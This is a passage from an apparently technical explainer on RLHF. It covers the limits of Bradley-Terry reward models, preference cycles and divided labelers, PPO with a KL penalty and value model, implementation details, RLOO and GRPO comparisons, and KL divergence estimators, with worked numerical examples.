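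These assumptions place all answers to a prompt on one scale, so accuracy, politeness and brevity must combine into a single number. They also rule out cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Finally, they treat judges as a single population whose members disagree only because of random variation around a common score.

Bradley-Terry rules out cyclic preferences and also constrains how strong preferences can be relative to one another. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, and under Bradley-Terry they multiply, giving odds of 49 to 9 for A against C, or 84%. If people prefer A to C only 70% of the time, there is no cycle, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

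Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of the judges. They prove that Bradley-Terry can represent the preferences in a dataset exactly if, for each prompt, the process that produces the chosen answer is independent of the one that produces the rejected answer. A developer can arrange this by taking chosen answers from a strong model and rejected answers from a weak one. The fitted score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing the answer and the weak model's. Bradley-Terry can therefore fit the data perfectly even if this score doesn't match what people want.

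Pukdee and colleagues show that when the formula doesn't fit, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. The method therefore doesn't break down, but the closest model can still be a poor one.

### A cycle and a divided population

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair. The three score differences, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), sum to zero because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Raising A's score improves the fit for A against B and worsens it for C against A. These effects balance only when the first and third differences are equal, and the same reasoning for B makes the first and second equal. Since all three differences are equal and sum to zero, each must be zero.

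The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.69, while a model that could predict 70% for each comparison would reach 0.61. A developer looking only at the loss couldn't tell this dataset from one in which the judges chose at random.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule behind this result, which is that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. In the cycle, each answer wins 70% against one rival and 30% against the other, which averages 50%. The paper also proves that whenever preferences don't fit the formula, the scores depend on which answers the dataset compares.

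This means the fitted ranking can change with how often each pair is compared, even if people's preferences stay the same. If the dataset above had twice as many comparisons of A with B and nothing else changed, the best fit would put A first, C second and B last. It would correctly predict that A usually beats B, at 58% of the time. But it would also predict that C beats B and that A beats C, each 54% of the time, although people prefer B to C and C to A.

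It isn't necessary for any individual to have circular preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose two of three labelers prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. Under a common model of how people rank things, with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This may matter less in practice, because the cycle could be among mediocre answers that a good policy would never produce.

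Cycles also appear when language models judge the responses, as in many preference datasets. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo gave circular judgments in all four scenarios tested, generally more often when the competing models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, gave them more often than GPT-4-Turbo. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model switches between several orderings, each consistent on its own, which would produce cycles much as in the three-person example.

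A divided population can cause problems for the model even without cyclic preferences. Suppose 60% of judges pick a brief answer over a detailed one 90% of the time, and the other 40% pick the detailed answer 90% of the time. The brief answer then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model can fit that rate exactly with a score difference of about 0.32.

However, neither group prefers the brief answer 58% of the time. A single population with only a slight preference for brevity would produce the same data and the same scores. A policy trained only to maximize this reward would always give the brief answer, even though four in ten judges would reject it nine times out of ten. In practice, the KL penalty would keep the policy from going that far, but training would still shift everyone's answers toward brevity.

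*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone, however many are collected, can't reveal the mixture of preferences among the judges, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. A column identifying the judge would probably help too, because a developer could then look at several choices by the same person.

In this default, the loss determines how much weight each of the two groups gets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares standard reward learning to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining different people's interests. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the rule amounts to ranking answers by average win rate, a voting method known as the Borda count. The Borda count is a respectable method, but few people who train a reward model would know they had chosen it.

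### Models with more than one score

A preference model can represent a cycle if it takes both answers as input and directly predicts which one people will prefer. Munos and colleagues use such a model to look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, instead of a policy that maximizes a score. For the 70% cycle, that policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each.

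Munos and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They trained 12 versions, and only five won more than half of their comparisons against an ordinary RLHF baseline. The best won 59.8% and the weakest won 14.8%. They say they weren't trying to show that either approach is superior, and that a fair comparison is difficult because the two rely on different learned models. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it gives only weak grounds for replacing the default.

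Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation. To rank 100 answers, a reward model computes 100 scores, while a pairwise model that compares every pair makes 4,950 comparisons. The order of the two answers can also change the pairwise model's prediction.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving each answer a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle. Multiplying the preference scores by about 0.98 makes the model predict exactly 70% for each comparison in the example above. The model still processes each answer only once.

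Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of circular preferences and trained both kinds of model on them, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. The vector model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. The results confirm that the vectors can represent circular preferences, as expected mathematically, but they provide little evidence of how often real preferences are circular.

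On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the best vector model averaged 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9% when both started from Gemma-2B-it. When they started from the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%. Most RewardBench items are a choice between two answers to a prompt, so cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain the gains. The vector model's extra numbers may make it more flexible, which would matter less when the underlying language model is already strong.

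The results for policies trained with these models are more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges a policy's answers against those of a reference model. The vector model had a higher raw win rate in all 12 settings, but such judges tend to favor long answers, and it was behind in 10 after the benchmark's correction for length. Its policies wrote longer answers in every setting, averaging 3,249 tokens in one compared with 1,969 for Bradley-Terry, so most of the apparent improvement was probably due to length.

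Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a theoretical weakness in the vector model as well. If three answers are spaced evenly around the circle, no fourth answer can beat all of them. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle still leaves no room for a clear winner. They solve this by adding the ordinary Bradley-Terry score back in, so that the score represents overall quality and the vector represents only the circular part.

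The hybrid did better than both of its parts on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, with a reported gain of 1.23% on Gemma-2B-it. It did particularly well on prompts with several equally good answers, which matters because the two-column format can't record ties. Huang, Li and colleagues also report higher win rates for policies trained with the hybrid, including 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the length correction. They also changed the training algorithm for those runs, so the reward model may not account for all of the improvement.

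Another option is to keep one output but predict a range of possible scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes this approach and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of it.

### When a correct ordering is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the use of a single score but question whether it has to come from Bradley-Terry. They argue that a reward model exists to find good answers, so it only needs to put answers in the right order. It then doesn't matter whether the score difference corresponds to a 70% or an 84% chance that one answer is preferred. Any method that preserves the order will do, and Bradley-Terry is one of several.

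A simpler alternative is to split each pair of answers into separate examples labeled "won" and "lost", then train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's logit, its output before conversion to a probability, serves as the reward.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human judges, and they varied its error rate from 5% to 38%. To evaluate a trained reward model, they generated 500 answers to each test prompt and checked the quality of the one it scored highest. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, which came out ahead only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

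Human labels are probably noisier than that. If all the disagreements among the InstructGPT labelers were independent mistakes, their 73% agreement rate would mean each labeler was wrong about 16% of the time.

The simulated judges chose between answers according to the logistic function of a true score difference, exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Bradley-Terry still performed worse in most conditions, even though this setup favored it. Because the judges always followed this rule, the experiment can't show how either method handles cyclic preferences or divided populations. The reward models were also small networks or decision trees that worked from a fixed numerical summary of each text, so a library user who trains a whole language model might get different results.

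Sun and colleagues also had their simulated judges compare answers to different prompts, and this improved the reward models, especially when the answers to any one prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons would also help with the arbitrary constant, since they link the scores for one prompt to those for another. It's less clear that people could make these comparisons well. A simulated judge already has a score for every answer, but a person would have the odd task of deciding, for example, whether some advice about trousers is better than a summary of a tax law.

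The argument from ordering works for best-of-N sampling, the method used in these experiments. The system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which answer that is. Sun and colleagues also apply the argument to contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands alone.

The Bradley-Terry model requires a correct ordering of responses to exist. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, there is no such ordering. If two groups of annotators disagree about whether longer responses are better, each group has its own ordering, and pooling their choices gives the larger group's.

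The argument is also weaker for PPO, which maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty. Suppose three answers score 0, 1.2 and 2. Always giving the middle answer averages 1.2, while alternating between the worst and the best averages 1.0. If the top score becomes 10, the order is the same, but alternating now averages 5. The size of the gaps also determines whether the extra reward from a better answer exceeds the added KL penalty.

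Munos and colleagues found that maximizing the average Bradley-Terry score can produce a policy people like less than an alternative, even when the model describes their preferences perfectly. In their example, the answers score 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce the first answer twice as often as the second, as a strong KL penalty might require. Mixing only the first two answers gives the highest average score, but people prefer the third answer to that mixture by 50.5% to 49.5%. The scores contain no error, so this small gap comes entirely from maximizing their average.

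## PPO with a value model and a KL penalty in the reward

A reward model scores answers, but another algorithm has to train the policy to produce better ones. In the classic recipe, that algorithm is PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It was first used mainly for games and simulated robots.

### One training step

The policy first writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the code stores the probability of every token. The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model then computes probabilities for the same tokens.

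Next, the code spreads the KL penalty over the answer. Token t receives the reward

r_t = −β [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Added up over the whole answer, these rewards equal the penalized reward R(x, y).

In a 2023 blog post about OpenAI's original code, Huang and colleagues work through a tiny case in which the prompt is "usually", the answer is ", he would" and the score is 0.4. The table uses their log probabilities, a β of 0.15 and invented predictions from a value model. (The post adds the penalty where the formula subtracts it, presumably a slip, and the table follows the formula.)

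| Token | Log probability, policy | Log probability, reference | Reward | Value prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.65 | −3.32 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| he | −5.04 | −5.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| would | −3.23 | −3.87 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The policy gives "would" a higher probability than the reference model does, so the penalty subtracts about 0.10 from the score of 0.4. The comma and "he" have become less probable, so their penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus. This is normal for single tokens, although the penalty can't be negative when averaged over the policy's own answers.

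The value predictions are estimates, made just before each token, of all the reward still to come. The *advantage* measures how much better things went after a token than the value model had predicted. PPO code normally computes it with generalized advantage estimation, working backwards from the end of the answer:

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + λ A_{t+1}

For "he", the value model's prediction drops from 0.40 to 0.20, so δ is −0.19. The next token did 0.10 better than predicted, and with λ at 0.95 this raises the advantage of "he" to −0.09. The update will therefore make "he" less likely, even though the whole answer earned a positive reward. The value model lets PPO distinguish between tokens in this way even though the score arrives only at the end.

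The setting λ controls how much the calculation relies on the value model's later predictions, which researchers call bootstrapping. At λ = 0, the advantage of "he" would be −0.19 and depend entirely on the next prediction. At λ = 1, the code adds up the actual rewards to the end of the answer and uses the value model only as a baseline. Low values reduce noise, but any error in the predictions directly affects the update.

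The last part is the clipped update. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t), where ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the answers at the start of the step. With the usual ε of 0.2, making the comma more likely improves the objective until its probability has risen by 20%. After that the term stays at 1.2 × 0.26, about 0.31, and gives no gradient. Making "he" less likely improves the objective until its probability has fallen by 20%.

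Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but only the KL penalty discourages it from drifting far from where training began. Clipping limits movement from the policy that generated the current batch, so small changes can still add up to a large one over many batches.

In their summarization work, Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 answers and made four passes over each batch. The value model learns at the same time, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The code then discards the answers and generates new ones. A run of one million answers takes nearly 2,000 batches.

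### The penalty and its coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They used it to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were valid, and to preserve some variety in its answers. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Their sample without the penalty contains the phrase "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". People who compare chatbot answers usually notice nonsense without being asked to, so most later users have less need of the penalty for coherence, but they still need it to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are valid.

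The penalized reward has an exact best policy:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives both trousers answers a probability of 0.5 and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. At β = 1, the best policy chooses "Fix the hole." 73% of the time, and at β = 0.2 it does so 99.3% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues could compare PPO's results with the optimal policy on their simulated sentiment task, where they knew the true reward. A significant gap remained after two million continuations, the length of their main runs, but longer training largely closed it. How far a policy moves therefore depends on the length of training as well as β.

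This caused a practical problem. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary:

e = clip(KL / KL_target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target KL divergence is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The code clips this to 0.2, which raises β by 2%. The summarization experiments used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

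TRL and trlX copied the adaptive KL penalty from the style tasks, so a method for making research runs comparable became the normal way to train. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's code for those tasks has the same KL target as the two libraries, 6, but starts β at 0.15 instead of 0.2. The 2019 paper gives a target of 10 for the sentiment task.

The target of 6 also doesn't carry over well to longer text, because it applies to the whole answer. The style tasks had 24-token answers, so it allowed an average divergence of 0.25 per token. For a 240-token answer, the same target allows 0.025. A user who moved from film reviews to long chatbot answers without raising the target would have left it too low for the policy to change much.

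OpenRLHF's sample value of 0.01 is closer to the values OpenAI later found best for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. But the best value also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that overall performance dropped sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but improved with a 70-billion-parameter one. By that logic, the 350-million-parameter reward model in DeepSpeed-Chat's example probably needs a stronger penalty than most.

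A bug at OpenAI once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but because the penalty was flipped too, the policy stayed fluent while it learned to write whatever the reward model scored lowest. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model was soon writing nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues discovered the problem only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran.

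### Code-level details before language models

Most implementation differences don't produce such an obvious failure, and researchers who worked on simulated robots had already learned how hard they are to notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) compared several implementations of TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify. On a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, three implementations with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points. The paper also reports ten TRPO runs that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups differed by a statistically significant margin, so a comparison with five runs per method could find a significant difference even if the methods were identical.

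PPO was also sensitive to network size. On a hopping task, Henderson and colleagues got 2,790 points with two layers of 64 units and 61 points with layers of 400 and 300 units. They suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate or clipping range, so a default that works for one model can fail badly on another.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked why PPO did better than TRPO. OpenAI's standard PPO code contained nine extras that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without these extras. On the hopping task, TRPO scored 2,043 and PPO scored 2,142 without the extras. With them, TRPO scored 2,466 and PPO scored 2,513. Adding the extras therefore raised scores by about 400 points,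 while switching from TRPO to PPO raised them by less than 100. On the humanoid task, TRPO with the extras scored 1,030, compared with 806 for PPO with the extras.

They then removed clipping, PPO's defining feature, and tuned the other settings. The result matched PPO on the humanoid task and came close on the hopper task, but fell 13% short on a walking task. Clipping also failed to keep the probability ratios within its limits. All the ratios equal one when an update begins, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, which can already push them past the limits.

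Ziegler and colleagues used this code for their PPO runs, so some of what Engstrom and colleagues examined passed into RLHF. One example is value clipping, which limits how far the value model's predictions can move in one step. Engstrom and colleagues could fully test four extras, including value clipping, and they name the other three as necessary for PPO's best results. Yet Huang and colleagues still used value clipping in 2024, along with a λ of 0.95 and an ε of 0.2, both of which also appear in the robot experiments.

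### Reproducing OpenAI's results

Huang and two colleagues, one of them TRL's first author Leandro von Werra, ran into the same sort of problem when they tried to use PyTorch to match training curves that OpenAI had produced with TensorFlow in 2019. Both frameworks provide Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes, and both versions divide each change by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, ε (unrelated to the clipping range). This constant has the same effect throughout training in TensorFlow, but in PyTorch its effect is much smaller at first and grows over time. The same setting therefore gives larger early updates in PyTorch.

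Huang and colleagues replayed the same prompts, answers and rewards through PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam. After two passes, PyTorch's Adam had moved the policy about six times as far, measured by approximate KL divergence, and clipping took effect 4.4 times as often. One token had become 1.8 times as likely, while no token exceeded 1.2 times in TensorFlow. When they rewrote Adam in the TensorFlow style, the numbers nearly matched OpenAI's. The final performance of the smallest GPT-2 hardly changed, but the largest version, GPT-2 XL, drifted further, and the divergence in one sentiment run reached 17.5. Anyone who copies OpenAI's settings exactly into a PyTorch library with the built-in Adam still gets this difference.

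They left out summarization because training was slow and brittle. In 2024, Huang and a different group reproduced the main summarization results that Stiennon and colleagues had reported at OpenAI. They trained language models from the open Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using a single learning rate for every stage of training and four random seeds. Larger models did better throughout. A GPT judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

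Two of the runs with the smallest model went wrong. Their divergence from the reference model reached about 50 and 85. At their β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the policies gained more than that in score, so the reward PPO optimizes still rose. But the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and one policy had begun to write without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

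Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details. Many are bookkeeping, but a few can spoil a run without producing an error message.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, so the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability on each pass. For example, a token might have a log probability of −3.87 when the policy generates it and −3.60 when training begins. The ratio is then 1.31, which is outside the clipping range even though no weight has changed. If the token has a positive advantage, PPO would discard its update because of noise alone. The same noise makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, so that every ratio starts at exactly one.

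The reward model produces a score at every token, but its training corrects only the score at the end-of-text token. In one example, the scores before the end of the summary run from about −7 to 0.24, and the final one is 0.65. Code that reads the score one token too early therefore gets a number that was never trained to be meaningful. A summary with no end-of-text token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1, much as Ziegler and colleagues did with continuations that lacked a full stop in the right place. This also encourages the policy to finish within the length limit.

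The recommended starting point for the value model is a copy of the reward model, which gives mostly negative scores in the middle of an answer. The value model therefore starts with those scores and has to learn the correct values during PPO.

**The padding token** causes problems much earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. If a script also uses the end-of-text token as padding, fine-tuning ignores both, and Huang and colleagues observe that the model then often keeps writing instead of stopping. In PPO, its answers run to the length limit and have no valid score. Under the −1 rule, nearly every answer could receive the same reward, which leaves the model little to learn from. One line of setup code can undermine all three steps of the recipe, and the symptom appears only in the last. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to stop.

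Rescaling the rewards within each batch, an optional step from OpenAI's code, made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. The judge may have favored longer summaries, so this doesn't prove that rescaling harms quality.

### The case for simpler methods

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need PPO. PPO's designers had to control noisy updates to policies that began with random weights. An RLHF policy has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at each point in an answer it gives almost all the probability to a few tokens, so its updates should be much less noisy. Earlier work on robots fits this reasoning. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) drew on more than 250,000 experiments and found that the policy's initial choice of actions had a surprisingly large effect on performance.

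Ahmadian and colleagues also question whether each token should count as a separate action. The reward model scores only whole answers, and adding a token has no uncertain consequences, because the next state is just the text so far plus that token. They treat the whole answer as one action and use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Its update follows the average of

[R(x, y) − b] ∇ log π(y | x)

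where ∇ log π is the direction that makes the answer more likely and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. An answer better than the baseline becomes more likely and a worse one less likely. This requires no value model.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) improves the baseline by generating several answers to each prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first answer's baseline is 0.33, the average of the other three rewards, so its advantage is 0.67. The second answer's advantage is 0.13, and the last two get −0.40 each. Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. GRPO subtracts the average of all four rewards, 0.5, and in its original form divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The textbook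 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the two methods differ in practice mainly in clipping and in where they apply the KL penalty, which GRPO puts in the loss.

To test the argument, Ahmadian and colleagues first took PPO apart. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so reducing noise at the price of bias was a bad bargain. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly helped. They then compared complete methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers against human-written summaries or preferred dialogue answers. The win rates, in percent, were:

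| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The table's "vanilla policy gradient" row is PPO with λ at 1 and no clipping. It keeps the value model, so the table is more informative than the headline comparison between RLOO and PPO. On Llama, changing λ and dropping clipping gained 20.3 points, while replacing the value model and treating the answer as one action gained 3.0 more. The same two steps gained 2.8 and 0.3 points on summaries, and 7.2 and 1.5 on dialogue with Pythia. The experiment shows that the value model wasn't needed, but most of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE came from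 changing λ and dropping clipping.

Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs may also have been poor. On the dialogue task, their Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers of 16.5 tokens on average, compared with about 60 for RLOO. Answers that short are usually a sign that something in the setup needs fixing. Huang and colleagues used PPO to train a Pythia model of the same size on the same Reddit summaries, and it won nearly 80% of its comparisons, slightly more than Ahmadian and colleagues' best RLOO result. The judges and baselines differ in detail, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 12-point gap between the two PPO implementations is about as large as the gap Ahmadian and colleagues found between PPO and RLOO.

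RLOO still has practical advantages over PPO despite this objection. It needs one fewer model and has fewer settings to get wrong, and a method that only specialists can tune is a poor default for beginners. However, RLOO has to generate several answers per prompt, and generation was the slowest part of training when OpenRLHF's developers measured it. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't study whether their policies exploited errors in the reward model or have people judge the results.

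### Whether a value model is worth its cost

Developers of reasoning models reached a similar conclusion, and many dropped the value model. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the change to the memory and compute needed to hold and train a second large model, and to a belief that its estimates were too unreliable to justify them. PPO is also no longer among TRL's stable trainers.

Several papers from 2026 try to reverse this. *Le Critique* (2026) accepts that group methods often do better when the value model fits poorly, but points out that they give every token in an answer the same credit and that, with large groups, training has to wait for the slowest answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value model learned more from the same number of samples. It also found that using the average reward of eight answers as the prediction for every point within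 an answer is a poor approximation.

The value model's theoretical advantage is that it can distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that ordinary PPO value models can distinguish good answers from bad ones but largely miss how value changes within an answer. Such a model does roughly what RLOO's baseline does but needs far more memory. This similarity may explain why Ahmadian and colleagues lost nothing by removing their value model. The finding also suggests that people who rejected value models had mostly seen weak ones.

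Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, offer the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They argue that the answer depends on batch size. Each method estimates the direction in which the policy should move. Averaging over more answers reduces the noise in that estimate but not the bias from a faulty value model. They approximate how well the estimate lines up with the true direction as

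c / √(1 + ν / B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that remains once the noise is gone, where 1 is perfect alignment.

In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 4,000. With 128 answers per batch, PPO's alignment is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.17. The two are equal at about 8,000 answers. With 65,536, PPO reaches 0.80, its maximum, while GRPO reaches 0.92. Wei and colleagues measured these quantities directly on simulated robots, and the formula closely predicted the measured alignment.

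Their language-model results follow the same pattern. On math problems with a three-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. On long command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with little bootstrapping held up best in large batches, consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier findings about λ.

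Task length also mattered. On the simulated robots, where Wei and colleagues could vary length by itself, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up as episodes grew longer. If the same holds for language, the timing of the defaults looks unlucky. The first libraries required a value model when answers were a few dozen tokens long and it helped little, and the field dropped it just as answers grew to thousands of tokens.

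Accounting for computing time can reverse the ranking of PPO and GRPO. On the command-line tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

A standard PPO trainer may not bring the same benefit. Wei and colleagues trained their value models in advance and showed them information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions and the tests used for grading. They also replaced PPO's clipping with a different rule in both methods. Each command-line result comes from a single training run, and all the language tasks had answers that a program could check. Preference training would lack the setup's most unusual advantage because it has no reference solution to show the value model.

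## The KL penalty as a loss term

In the PPO recipe, the KL penalty is part of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, moved the penalty into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. An answer's advantage then depends only on how its score compares with the scores of other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient β of 0.04. Its seven-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

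Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss changes how it affects training, even though training subtracts an estimate of the same divergence either way. Reinforcement learning treats a reward as a fixed number, whereas software such as PyTorch differentiates a loss automatically. It computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each weight in the model, and training then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An estimate of the divergence can have the correct value but the wrong gradient.

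### Three estimators

To calculate the exact divergence at one position in an answer, the code needs the probability of every possible next token under both models. That takes a lot of memory, because modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, according to Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*. Most training code therefore looks only at the token the policy actually generated. If w is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's, the three common estimators are

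K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)² / 2

K3 = w − 1 − log w

The labels come from a blog post by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. K1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so it is correct on average. But it is noisy, and it is negative for about half of all samples even though the divergence can't be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the same problem in language models and proposes a less noisy replacement. K2 is never negative and varies less, but it is slightly biased.

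K3 adds w − 1 to K1. The average of w over the policy's own tokens is one, so the extra term averages zero and the estimate stays correct on average. The extra term also tends to be high when K1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.42 times for K3. When the true divergence was 0.5, it was 2 times for K1 and 1.7 times for K3, and K2 was too high by 25%. Schulman concluded that K3 appeared to be strictly better than K2.

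The post is about measuring a divergence, often as a diagnostic during reinforcement learning, and doesn't discuss gradients. *DeepSeekMath* cites it for K3 and describes the estimator as unbiased and always positive. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says K3 helps to stabilize training because it has low noise and is never negative. These are good reasons to monitor a run with K3, but GRPO used it in its loss to change the policy.

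### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Average after differentiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 |

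The last column gives the gradient with respect to the policy's logit, which the logistic function σ converts into the probability of A. For the true divergence, this gradient is 0.222. Because it is positive, training will lower the logit and bring the probability of A back towards 0.5.

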